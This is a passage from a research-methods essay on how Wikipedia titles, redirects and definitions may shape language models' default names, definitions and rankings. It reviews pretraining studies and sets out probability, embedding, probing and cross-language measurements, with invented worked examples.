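Small samples fail because each article's perplexity goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the model's training data. An editor who adds a list of foreign names to an opening makes it harder to predict, and one who replaces a clumsy sentence with a plain one makes it easier. Suppose that such edits typically move an article's perplexity by 4% and that training on a particular month's version lowers it by 0.5%. For one article, the noise is eight times the size of the effect. If the edits to different articles are independent, averaging over n articles divides the noise by the square root of n:

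| Articles | Noise in the average | Effect of matching the version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a method that works for Wikipedia as a whole fails for a single article. Renaming an article or rewording its definition also changes only a few of the 512 tokens. The average can mislead too, since a corpus that best matches 2019 Wikipedia overall may still contain mostly 2021 copies of the article on Kyiv.

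The benchmark in *TiC-LM* (2025) separates passages that changed between successive Wikipedia snapshots from those that stayed the same, so that researchers can measure a model's perplexity on each group. For a retitled article, a researcher could measure only the sentences that contain the name, in their old and new forms, and use the unchanged sentences as a control. This removes the noise from unrelated edits, but a model may predict "Kyiv" well because it trained on newspapers. To learn how often the model saw the new title on Wikipedia, the researcher has to count copies of the article in the training data.

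### How old copies outvote a new title

If the corpus is open, the count is straightforward. The researcher searches for the article's text, sorts the copies by title or opening sentence, and multiplies the number of copies in each group by the number of passes the model made over the source that contains them. Cheng and colleagues' search is a good starting point, but it looks at only ten matches per article, so the limit should be higher for widely copied articles.

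Suppose a corpus contains a Wikipedia snapshot taken just after editors renamed an article. The corpus also contains web pages with twelve more copies of the article, ten under the old title and two under the new one, and the model makes one pass over those pages.

| Training data | Times with old title | Times with new title | New title's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 10 | 2 | 17% |
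| Web pages and one pass over the snapshot | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Web pages and three passes over the snapshot | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| One web copy of each kind and three passes over the snapshot | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Adding the new snapshot once raises the new title's share by only six percentage points. With the same web pages, the model would need eight passes over the snapshot to see the two titles equally often. Removing the extra web copies raises that share far more than repeating the snapshot does. The second and third rows resemble RedPajama, in which old copies outnumber the new snapshot. The last row resembles the Pile, in which the repeated snapshot outweighs a small amount of web text.

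The old name also survives in other articles inside the snapshot. Suppose the retitled article uses its new name 100 times, other articles mention the subject by name 2,000 times, and editors have updated 30% of those mentions. The snapshot then contains the new name 700 times and the old one 1,400 times, so the model sees the old name twice as often on each pass. Giving Wikipedia a higher weight would then strengthen the old name until editors updated more of the mentions. The same dilution affects a changed definition, and it would weaken the effect of a deliberate campaign of edits, for instance to articles on animal welfare.

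These shares do not predict how often the model will use each name, because books and news reports also influence that choice, and a model may learn differently from text that carries the name of its source. OLMo 2 trained on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year at which the model stopped using the past tense moved two years later during the second stage, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The text in that stage also implied later years, so a short final stage can evidently change a pattern that a model learned from much more data. Three passes over Wikipedia at the end of training might therefore affect a model more than three at the start.

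### When more Wikipedia changes nothing

Extra exposure to Wikipedia may have no visible effect. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) took T5, a Google model trained mainly on C4, and trained it further on English Wikipedia with the same task of filling in random gaps in the text. They then had it answer questions without looking anything up. Wikipedia articles contain the answers to many of these questions, but the extra training had "virtually no effect" on the scores. Roberts and colleagues suggest that T5 had already seen many Wikipedia articles in C4.

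They also trained a T5 model from scratch on Wikipedia alone for up to a trillion tokens, which is more than 200 passes through the text. It did much worse than the ordinary model, probably because it fit a small body of text too closely.

Training the largest of the original T5 models to fill in names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences raised its score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 50.1% to 60.5%. Hiding random spans of text in the same sentences brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from what the model had to predict. This is a reason not to treat the number of times a model trained on an article as a measure of the article's influence.

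The T5 result is weaker evidence about retitled articles. Its extra Wikipedia text mostly repeated facts already in C4, while a snapshot taken after a retitling contains a name that the older copies lack. The questions also tested whether the model could recall a fact, and a model can recall both names of a city without changing the one it uses by default. A closer test would train one copy of a model further on the old version of an article and another copy on the new version, for the same number of passes, and compare the names they use.

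## How much weight a model gives to one source

Counting copies of an article treats every copy as equal. Ordinary pretraining does much the same, because it adjusts a model's weights by the same rule whether a sentence comes from Wikipedia or a forum. If Wikipedia's sentences affect the model more than their number suggests, the model must have learned to recognise the source, or its writing style, and to store more of what such text contains. Researchers have tested whether models can learn to do this, mostly using invented facts.

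### Useful text among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of people who do not exist. Each biography gives six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, and a program varies the wording each time. Because the program picks the facts at random, the researchers could calculate the least information a model must have stored to be as accurate as it was:

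capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

After training on each fact 1,000 times, a model stored about 2 bits of information per parameter (weight). After 100 times, it stored about 1 bit per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters held about 100 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed these useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that each appeared less than once on average during training. In some runs, they also put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. The last column compares each result with the result for 100 exposures and no junk.

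| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 100% |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | as low as 5% |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 33% |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 67% |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |
| 7/8 repetitive junk, about only 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |

Nothing in the training explained the marker, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The useful biographies were as fictitious as the junk and had the same style. They differed only in being repeated, so the marker indicated which text was worth storing, regardless of whether it was true. The experiment is good evidence that a label can raise the amount a model stores from one source. But no other text contradicted the useful facts, so it doesn't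 test whether the model would favor that source over others that disagreed with it.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model could use the name to predict the text but did not have to predict the name itself. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to match the first model, which therefore used 33% less data. One point is a small gap for an experiment they ran once, although they also found gains with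 other model sizes and two other corpora.

Putting a web address in the prompt changed the answers of the model trained with addresses. On a test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples, it got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Choosing a suitable invented address for each of the ten tests raised its average from 56.7 to 57.2, but hardly helped the ordinary model. Both models wrote less toxic text when prompted with Wikipedia's address, and the model trained with addresses improved more. Gao and colleagues conclude from trials with scrambled addresses that the address mainly groups together documents from one source.

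A model trained like this might give Wikipedia's definition of a contested concept when the prompt contains Wikipedia's address, but otherwise give a different definition, which would be its conceptual default.

Other studies from 2025 found narrower benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put full web addresses before 90% of their training text. With five worked examples in each test prompt, their model did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one after 100 billion. Without the examples, the two models finished with almost the same score, 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the gain from leaving out these labels at the end of training, perhaps because their data, model and tests were different.

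*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that a fine-grained score for a page's quality sped up training about as much as the page's address did, although coarser quality labels had not helped. Using both added nothing. The researchers suggest that the end of a full address acts as a short synopsis, which makes the page easier to predict. On Wikipedia, the end of the address is the article's title. If a developer uses full addresses as labels, renaming an article therefore puts the new name in front of the text as well as in it.

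In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that labelling training data can make a model worse at completing unlabelled strings. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and labelled half of the training strings with the rules behind them. They then gave each model the start of a new string, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, a model trained with three of the five possible labels succeeded 7% of the time, and a model trained with all five never succeeded. Given ten symbols, the same models succeeded 83%, 88% and 74% of the time.

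Models trained with more labels were evidently worse at working out from a short prompt which rules applied. A question such as "What is cultural Marxism?" is also short, so labels might help a model learn from Wikipedia without leading it to answer in Wikipedia's terms. However, this evidence comes from artificial grammars, which are very different from English.

Some developers already label their training data by source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a released model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. Anyone testing a model for Wikipedia's influence should check whether its developer used similar labels.

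### How often a fact appears

The evidence for repetition is stronger than the evidence for labels. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, for one to six passes through the text. They first marked the mentions of each person, place or thing, including nicknames and pronouns, so they could count the passages in which a question's subject and its answer appear together. This count predicted the models' correct answers better than the number of passages about either one, and better than the Wikipedia page's view count.

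On facts whose subject and answer often appear together, the best of these models got 66% right, about the same as OLMo-1B (66%) and Pythia-1.4B (67%), even though those two had trained on far more text from many sources. Across all the facts, most of them rare, the scores were only 7.4%, 10.4% and 8.7%, respectively. Larger models learned more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly more of the rarer ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same link between frequency and recall in several languages, and finds that it emerges early in training.

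A researcher studying a contested concept should count passages that connect the term to a particular definition. A thousand passing mentions of "cultural Marxism" may affect a model's definition less than fifty passages that call it a conspiracy theory.

A model can also fail to learn a fact that appears very often in its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web pages and varied the biographies' share. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies at a 30% share, but recalled 80% of the facts at 40%. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

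Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. Training gives room to whatever most improves the model's predictions, and a fact below a certain frequency isn't worth the room it takes up. That frequency falls as the model grows:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's size, and α measures how quickly its error on web text falls as size increases. In the experiment, the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. The Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a similar pattern, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency.

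With enough repetition, Allen-Zhu and Li's models recovered most of their lost capacity, but Gu and colleagues' small model did not. This is probably because random junk contained little that a model could learn, whereas real web pages contain many patterns that take up its capacity.

Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens, but the threshold applies to each fact separately, so a fact that many other sites repeat can pass it whatever Wikipedia's share. Gu and colleagues found that discarding half of a set of Wikipedia biographies let a model learn four times as many facts, because the remaining biographies appeared more often in training.

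The wording of the repetitions matters too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a four-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 2.9% of the questions correctly when they taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 36.8% when they used varied examples. If pretraining works similarly, ten copies of a Wikipedia definition influence a model less than ten different paraphrases of it.

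### When texts disagree

Unlike these invented facts, a contested concept has rival definitions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that came with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions when the incorrect ones contained random errors, but 49% when the incorrect ones all followed the same false rule. Models with up to three billion parameters produced similar results.

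When the false rule was consistent, how often it appeared determined which solution the model favoured. The model rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Krestnikov also made a second version of paragraphs from Wikipedia, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions favoured the true one in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

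Rival definitions are more like the consistent rule than random errors, because each side repeats its own version. The 72% figure also suggests how a modest majority in the training data could become a firm default, since the model's most likely answer can match the majority view even when 40% of the text contradicts it.

When two conflicting claims appear equally often, style can affect which one a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave Llama 2 further training on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version's facts the higher probability 64% of the time. The figure was 61% against social media posts and 50% against scientific reports. Wikipedia's formal prose may therefore give it a small advantage over a forum, but probably none over a newspaper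 or a journal.

Li and colleagues reversed this preference by adding neutral-style texts that supported the novel-style version of some people's lives nine times as often as the newspaper version. The model then favoured the novel style for other people too, even without such support. In a similar test with invented newspaper names, the model favoured new facts from the newspapers that most other texts had agreed with.

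Wikipedia agrees with other sources on most subjects, and a model might apply what it learned from that agreement to a subject on which Wikipedia stands alone. This is the best reason to think that Wikipedia might have more influence than its share of the training data would suggest. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of carry-over in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on tagged statements about who was who. Statements with one tag always fitted the other training data, and statements with a second tag never did. When they then trained the model on statements about new aliases, it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

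Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the idea with Wikipedia and 4chan, but the effect they found was small. When they asked the model directly who was behind an alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

The effect may not get stronger as AI improves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models were no better at weighing the reliability of sources in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that repetition could reverse a model's preference among such sources.

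### Common and obscure concepts

Suppose a model trains on W passages from Wikipedia and its copies that define a concept one way, and on R passages from elsewhere that define it another way. If a Wikipedia passage counts w times as much as any other, then:

Wikipedia's effective share = wW / (wW + R)

| Concept | W | R | Share if w = 1 | Share if w = 2 | Share if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
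| Common | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| In between | 300 | 600 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Obscure | 30 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 94% |

These numbers are invented, and none of these experiments measured w for Wikipedia. Setting w to ten is generous, because it matches the gain from Allen-Zhu and Li's marker at 100 exposures to each useful fact, in an experiment where those facts had no competing versions.

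For a common concept, the model's default should follow the rest of the web even if w is ten. Renaming the "Kiev" article or rewriting the lead of "Gaza genocide" should therefore have little effect on its own, unless the other sources are almost evenly split. For a moderately common concept, the result depends on w, so a preference for Wikipedia would be easiest to detect there.

A model should reproduce Wikipedia's definition of an obscure concept even if Wikipedia gets no extra weight in training, provided the model learns any definition at all. Fifty passages may be too few for a small model, which might then base its definition on the words in the concept's name. Wikipedia should have the most influence on concepts that few other sources define but that appear often enough for the model to learn. Larger models should be able to learn more obscure concepts, so Wikipedia's influence should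 extend to more of them. A researcher could test this by asking models of different sizes from one family to define the same obscure concept. The smallest should give vague or inconsistent definitions, and the larger ones should give definitions closer to Wikipedia's.

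## Measuring a model's default name, definition and ranking

Researchers need separate measures for a model's default name, its ranking, and how close its definition is to Wikipedia's, but the preparation is the same for all three. They turn off any search tool, finalize the prompts before seeing any answers, and keep contested wording out of the prompts where possible. "What was Climategate?" can't show which name a model prefers, because the name is in the question. It is better to use a description, such as "In November 2009, someone published thousands of emails from a British climate research centre." This affair is the main example below, and all the figures for it are invented.

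### Comparing rival names

The researcher writes a sentence that either name could complete, stops just before the name, and has the model compute each name's probability. The description above could continue with "Journalists still write about". Since "journalists" might favour a popular nickname, other versions should use "historians" or "scientists".

| | "Climategate" | "the Climatic Research Unit email controversy" |
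|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.017 | 0.000084 |
| Log-probability | −4.07 | −9.38 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.36 | −1.56 |
| Log-probability without the description | −13.8 | −20.0 |
| Gain from the description | 9.7 | 10.6 |

The raw probabilities favour "Climategate" by about 200 to one, the per-token figures favour it slightly, and the last row favours the longer title. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers use such corrections because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so raw scores often favour the shortest answer. Besides dividing by tokens or subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question, they can divide by bytes, units of stored text that don't depend on how a model splits words.

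Raw probability is the right measure of a conceptual default, because a model seldom writes a long name partly because it is long. Averaging over tokens can also overcorrect for length, since the end of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that take two tokens with plural verbs that take one, and the per-token average favoured the two-token verbs at every point after early training.

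Subtracting shows how strongly the description points to a name, which helps test whether a model knows an unusual name at all. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, uses this correction for some multiple-choice tests but not for yes-or-no questions, because a model should be able to produce words as common as "yes" and "no" without help.

Raw probabilities are easier to read as shares:

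share of a name = its probability / total probability of all the candidate names

Here "Climategate" has a share of 99.5%. But adding or even duplicating a candidate changes the shares, as *JET* (2026) notes of the same formula. The researcher should therefore fix the list of candidates in advance and add together the probabilities of minor variants, such as "the CRU email controversy". When one name begins with another, the shorter name always has at least as high a probability, because any text that continues with "Gaza genocide accusation" also continues with "Gaza genocide". Scoring each name together with the full stop after it solves this.

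To compare two models, the researcher looks at how the odds change. If the share of "Kyiv" against "Kiev" is 25% in the earlier model and 40% in the later one, the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3. When both models split text into tokens the same way, most of the effect of length cancels out.

When a developer doesn't release probabilities, the researcher can ask the model many times to write a paragraph about the described event and count the names it uses. Asking the model which name is right doesn't measure its default name, because it might give one name when asked and use another in ordinary prose.

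A researcher who tests several names should report each result, because an average can hide exceptions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models assign higher probability to 46 prescribed Ukrainian expressions or to nonstandard alternatives that copy another language. On average, the models preferred the prescribed form 77% of the time. They scored much higher than that on most items but below 50% on seven, where they preferred what Ukrainian speakers actually say. Some of these failures disappeared in models adapted to Ukrainian. The score for one expression rose from 9% to 75%. Models that usually prefer official forms can therefore still prefer common usage in particular cases, and they could likewise prefer a common name over a new Wikipedia title.

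### Scoring definitions

To measure the default definition, the researcher asks the model to define the concept in one sentence, using several neutral wordings, and collects many answers. The prompts have to name the concept, and the name could affect the definition, so the researcher uses each rival name in turn. The researcher then compares every answer with the first sentence of Wikipedia's lead, taken from the relevant snapshot, and with a rival definition.

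The usual tool is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a score near 1 means that two lists are almost the same. The useful quantity is a difference:

margin = average similarity to Wikipedia's lead − average similarity to the rival

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a competing definition to compare it against. Heiman (2025), in *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions*, compared models' definitions of 300 terms with those in the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each defined every term 25 times, five times for each of five prompts. The models' average similarity to the first sentence of the official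 definition was between 0.57 and 0.59.

Heiman concludes that the models capture the core meaning of most terms. However, the scores behind the average range from 0.06 to 0.94, with "East Asian monsoon" near the top and "poverty" near the bottom. The low score for "poverty" could mean that the models follow another organisation's definition, or that they express the same idea in other words. A second reference definition would help separate these explanations.

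Rephrasing the question made little difference. Each model's definitions of the same term had an average similarity of at least 0.96, although GPT-4o-mini sometimes defined "projection" as a psychological defence and sometimes as a forecast. Telling Llama to follow the IPCC glossary raised its score only from 0.57 to 0.60. Either the model had not stored the official wording or naming the glossary was not enough to make the model reproduce it.

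Suppose Wikipedia defines the email affair as a hacking incident and a rival text defines it as a scandal over scientists' conduct. A model's answers score 0.66 against Wikipedia's definition and 0.61 against the rival one, a margin of 0.05. The researcher then rewrites the Wikipedia sentence twice without changing its meaning, and the margin becomes 0.02 with one version and 0.08 with the other. Since wording alone can move the margin by 0.06, a margin of 0.05 is too small to show that the model prefers Wikipedia's definition.

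This check follows *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026). Mamaev and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 competing definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, protest and hate speech, and asked the models to decide whether each text in a collection was an example of the concept. Swapping one definition for another changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the decisions. Paraphrasing a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2%, which they call the paraphrase floor. For every concept and model, swapping definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many decisions as paraphrasing. The 61.0% was for fake news, where the texts were single sentences that lacked facts some definitions required, so it is weak evidence of how the model understands the concept.

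The same design could reveal which definition a model applies when the prompt doesn't supply one. Definitions of protest differ on whether they include labour strikes, for example. A researcher could ask the model whether various strikes are protests and see which definition best predicts its answers. That definition may differ from the one the model gives when asked to define protest.

Embeddings also have trouble with short phrases that change a claim's meaning. "Israel has been accused of genocide" and "Israel is committing genocide" may get similar scores because they share a subject and most of their words, but the "Gaza genocide" test is meant to measure the difference between them. For such cases, the researcher should write a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer attribute the charge to someone?", and have readers apply it without knowing which model wrote each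 answer.

### Whole articles from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) compared models with Wikipedia on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Each model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in its own articles to new subjects. Another model took up to ten claims from each article in a sample and checked them against Wikipedia.

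Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 articles in a random sample of 1,000 written by GPT-5-mini. It supported 68.4% of the claims in those 567 articles, contradicted 1.2% and left the rest unsettled. Wikipedia supported more of the claims about famous subjects, reaching 86.0% when Saeed and Razniewski used the subjects of 1,000 of its most edited articles.

The second set of articles had nearly the same meaning as Wikipedia's but used different words. The similarity between embeddings was 0.77, while the similarity in vocabulary was 0.26 and the overlap in three-word sequences was 2.6%. A model's output can therefore match Wikipedia on most facts without repeating its sentences, so low word overlap is weak evidence against Wikipedia's influence. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, had a vocabulary score of 0.49. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia's software looks up Wikipedia's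 text and rewrites it.

Articles can be similarly accurate but frame a subject differently. In another test, the models wrote articles from left-leaning, conservative and neutral points of view. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 content words than the conservative ones did. Yet the accuracy of the claims differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two viewpoints. A fact-check could also miss a change of definition.

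An article that a model writes from memory can provide all three measurements. Its links show what the model calls other subjects, its first sentence gives a definition, and the order of its sections gives a ranking. The links might also show whether the model treats a merged concept as a separate subject, but a missing article proves little. When three models had each written about 120,000 articles, only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections, because early choices of links led the models to write about different things. Asking for an encyclopedia article may also prompt a model to imitate Wikipedia, so researchers should compare the articles with answers to ordinary questions.

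### Recording what comes first

To measure a ranking, the researcher asks the model about a term or dispute in many ways and records which sense or claim each answer presents first. If a question names two options, half of the prompts should list them in reverse order, since a model may favour the option listed first.

In the email example, the researcher tests whether the model's answers begin with the accusations against the scientists or with the inquiries that followed. The researcher asks ten paraphrases of the question 20 times each, and the accusations come first in 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 12, 10, 9, 7 and 6 of the answers, or 124 of 200 (62%). Because answers to the same paraphrase resemble each other, the researcher treats each paraphrase as a single observation. This gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 77%, which includes 50%, so the model may have no firm default. Treating all 200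 answers as independent would give an interval of about 55% to 69% and make the accusations appear to lead clearly. Narrowing the interval would require more paraphrases, because more answers to the same ten would hardly change it.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, studied how models rank the senses of 49 ambiguous names that could each refer to a company or something else. They first checked that six models could describe both senses of each name. Then they gave the models lists such as "Jaguar, Puma, Penguin" and asked them to group the items by what they had in common. All six treated the animal and fruit names as animals and fruits, but treated names such as Ford and Boeing as companies rather than people. A weakness of this method is that a model may read "Jaguar" as an animal only because "Penguin" is in the same list.

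The preferred sense also affected later answers. When a question implied a sense without stating it, such as by asking for a founding year, the models chose the right sense 85.4% of the time if it was the one they preferred and 74.5% if it wasn't. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of them took Boeing to be a person. Sedova and colleagues link these preferences to popularity on Wikipedia, where the page on the company Boeing has nearly 1.5 times as many views as the page on its founder. But page views reflect public interest, which also determines how often other websites mention each sense, so the link is not evidence that Wikipedia's choice of primary topic shaped the models.

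Asking a model directly whether a name is ambiguous worked badly. Only one of the six models identified all 49 names as ambiguous, even though every model had just described both senses. The order in which a model lists the senses in ordinary answers is better evidence than its answer to a direct question about ambiguity.

### The language of the question

A default in one language may not hold in another. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of 726 questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. Each question lists the countries that claim a territory and asks which one it belongs to. The researchers compared the log-probabilities of the countries' names for most of the models, but read GPT-4's answers because its probabilities were not available.

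They measured bias by how much more often a model names the country in control when the question is in that country's language:

bias = (score in the controlling country's language − score in the other claimants' languages) / score in the other claimants' languages

GPT-4 scored 76.9% in the first case and 63.2% in the second, a bias of about 22%. When asked about Crimea, it named Russia if the question was in Russian and Ukraine if it was in Ukrainian. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut the bias to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of a claimant country raised it to about 34%. Prompts for measuring a default should therefore not assign the model a role.

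BorderLines took its list of territories and the countries that control them from an English Wikipedia article, so it also measures agreement with Wikipedia. In English, GPT-4 named the same country as Wikipedia for 79.5% of the territories that Wikipedia lists as controlled by a single country. But newspapers and government websites usually name the same countries.

The language effect persists in recent models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but how strongly depended on the language. Asking only which side a model favours could miss this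 difference.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, tested whether Wikipedia could explain why language models name different inventors in different languages. They asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages and collected 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of radio in 85% of Russian answers and 48% of answers in other languages. Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that person by about 80%.

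Controlling for the length of Wikipedia articles in a claimant's language reduced the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50, and length had no clear effect of its own. This is evidence against article length simply causing this effect. Titles or opening definitions could still matter, since a short article can have a very influential first sentence.

Answers also gave one inventor as settled fact more often when the question named no candidates (11.2%) than when it named two (3.1%), so open questions are better for finding a default. The two models that Guey and colleagues used to code the answers agreed 98.4% of the time on who an answer named, but only 79.1% of the time on whether it treated credit as settled, partly disputed or fully open. Recording simple features, such as which claim comes first, is therefore likely to be more reliable than judging tone.

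Some benchmarks score disputed answers as right or wrong. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), only two of 17 models gave consistent and fully correct answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English. The consistency result is useful for measuring defaults, but "correct" means matching the benchmark's scoring key. Search can also distort a measurement. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) returned to the BorderLines disputes and found that giving models articles from a country's state media shifted their answers towards that country's claims.

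### Training a linear probe

All these methods measure a model's output. A researcher with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from those numbers.

To find out whether a model distinguishes conspiracy theories from academic theories, for example, the researcher collects many undisputed examples of both and puts each name into the same neutral sentences. The model processes the sentences, and the researcher saves the activations at the name from one layer. The probe then computes:

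score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of "conspiracy theory" = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The h values are the activations. Training adjusts the w values and b until the probabilities match the labels, while the language model's weights stay the same. The researcher then tests the probe on names outside its training set and repeats the process for other layers.

A probe can score well by memorising its labels. To check for this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, trained the same kind of classifier on random numbers instead of activations. Only a result that clearly beats this baseline suggests that the model itself represents the information.

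Accuracy can mislead too. If 50 of 1,000 concepts are conspiracy theories, a probe that never predicts "conspiracy theory" is 95% accurate. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a probe that predicted which objects were in a box after a series of moves was 88% accurate on CodeLlama 13B. But it found only 29% of the objects that were there (recall), and only 13% of its "present" predictions were right (precision). Researchers should report recall and precision as well as accuracy.

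### Testing a redirect

If a redirect taught a model that two names mean the same thing, the model's activations for those names should be close together. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations for different names of the same person, place or organisation formed a cluster in five models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, though it did not study redirects. A model's activation at a word reflects only the text up to that word, so the researchers entered each sentence twice and used the name's activations in the second copy, which could reflect the whole sentence.

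Their score is 1 when an entity's activations form a separate cluster. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities with several names, well above the baselines, but did worse when the names looked very different. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés, Llama 2 7B scored 0.5. A high score for "Kiev" and "Kyiv" could therefore come from their similar spelling rather than from a Wikipedia redirect. "Climategate" and "Climatic Research Unit email controversy" would be a harder test because they look less alike.

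The sentences in Sakata and colleagues' data also contained clues about the subject, and the clusters became clearer as the model combined each name with its context. Some of the closeness between names may therefore come from the sentences. A redirect test should use sentences without such clues, such as "She wrote an essay about" followed by the name. The researcher would then rank 100 related names by how close their activations are to the old name's. If the redirect's target ranks 40th in a model trained before the redirect and third in one trained after it, and the ranks for similar pairs without a redirect don't change, the redirect is a plausible cause.

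The researcher must also decide which activations to use. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to recover names from the activation at each name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% for random three-token strings. When the model could also see the original sentence, the figure reached 93%. Morand et al. conclude that the last token generally doesn't hold the whole name. A redirect test should therefore also try averaging the activations over all of a name's tokens.

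Their method also suggests a test for redirects. They wanted the exact wording, so they counted "New York City" as a mistake when the activation came from "NYC". For a redirect, that kind of mistake would be informative. If an activation from "Kiev" leads a model to write "Kyiv", the model connects the two names and may prefer the new one.

### Testing a disputed category

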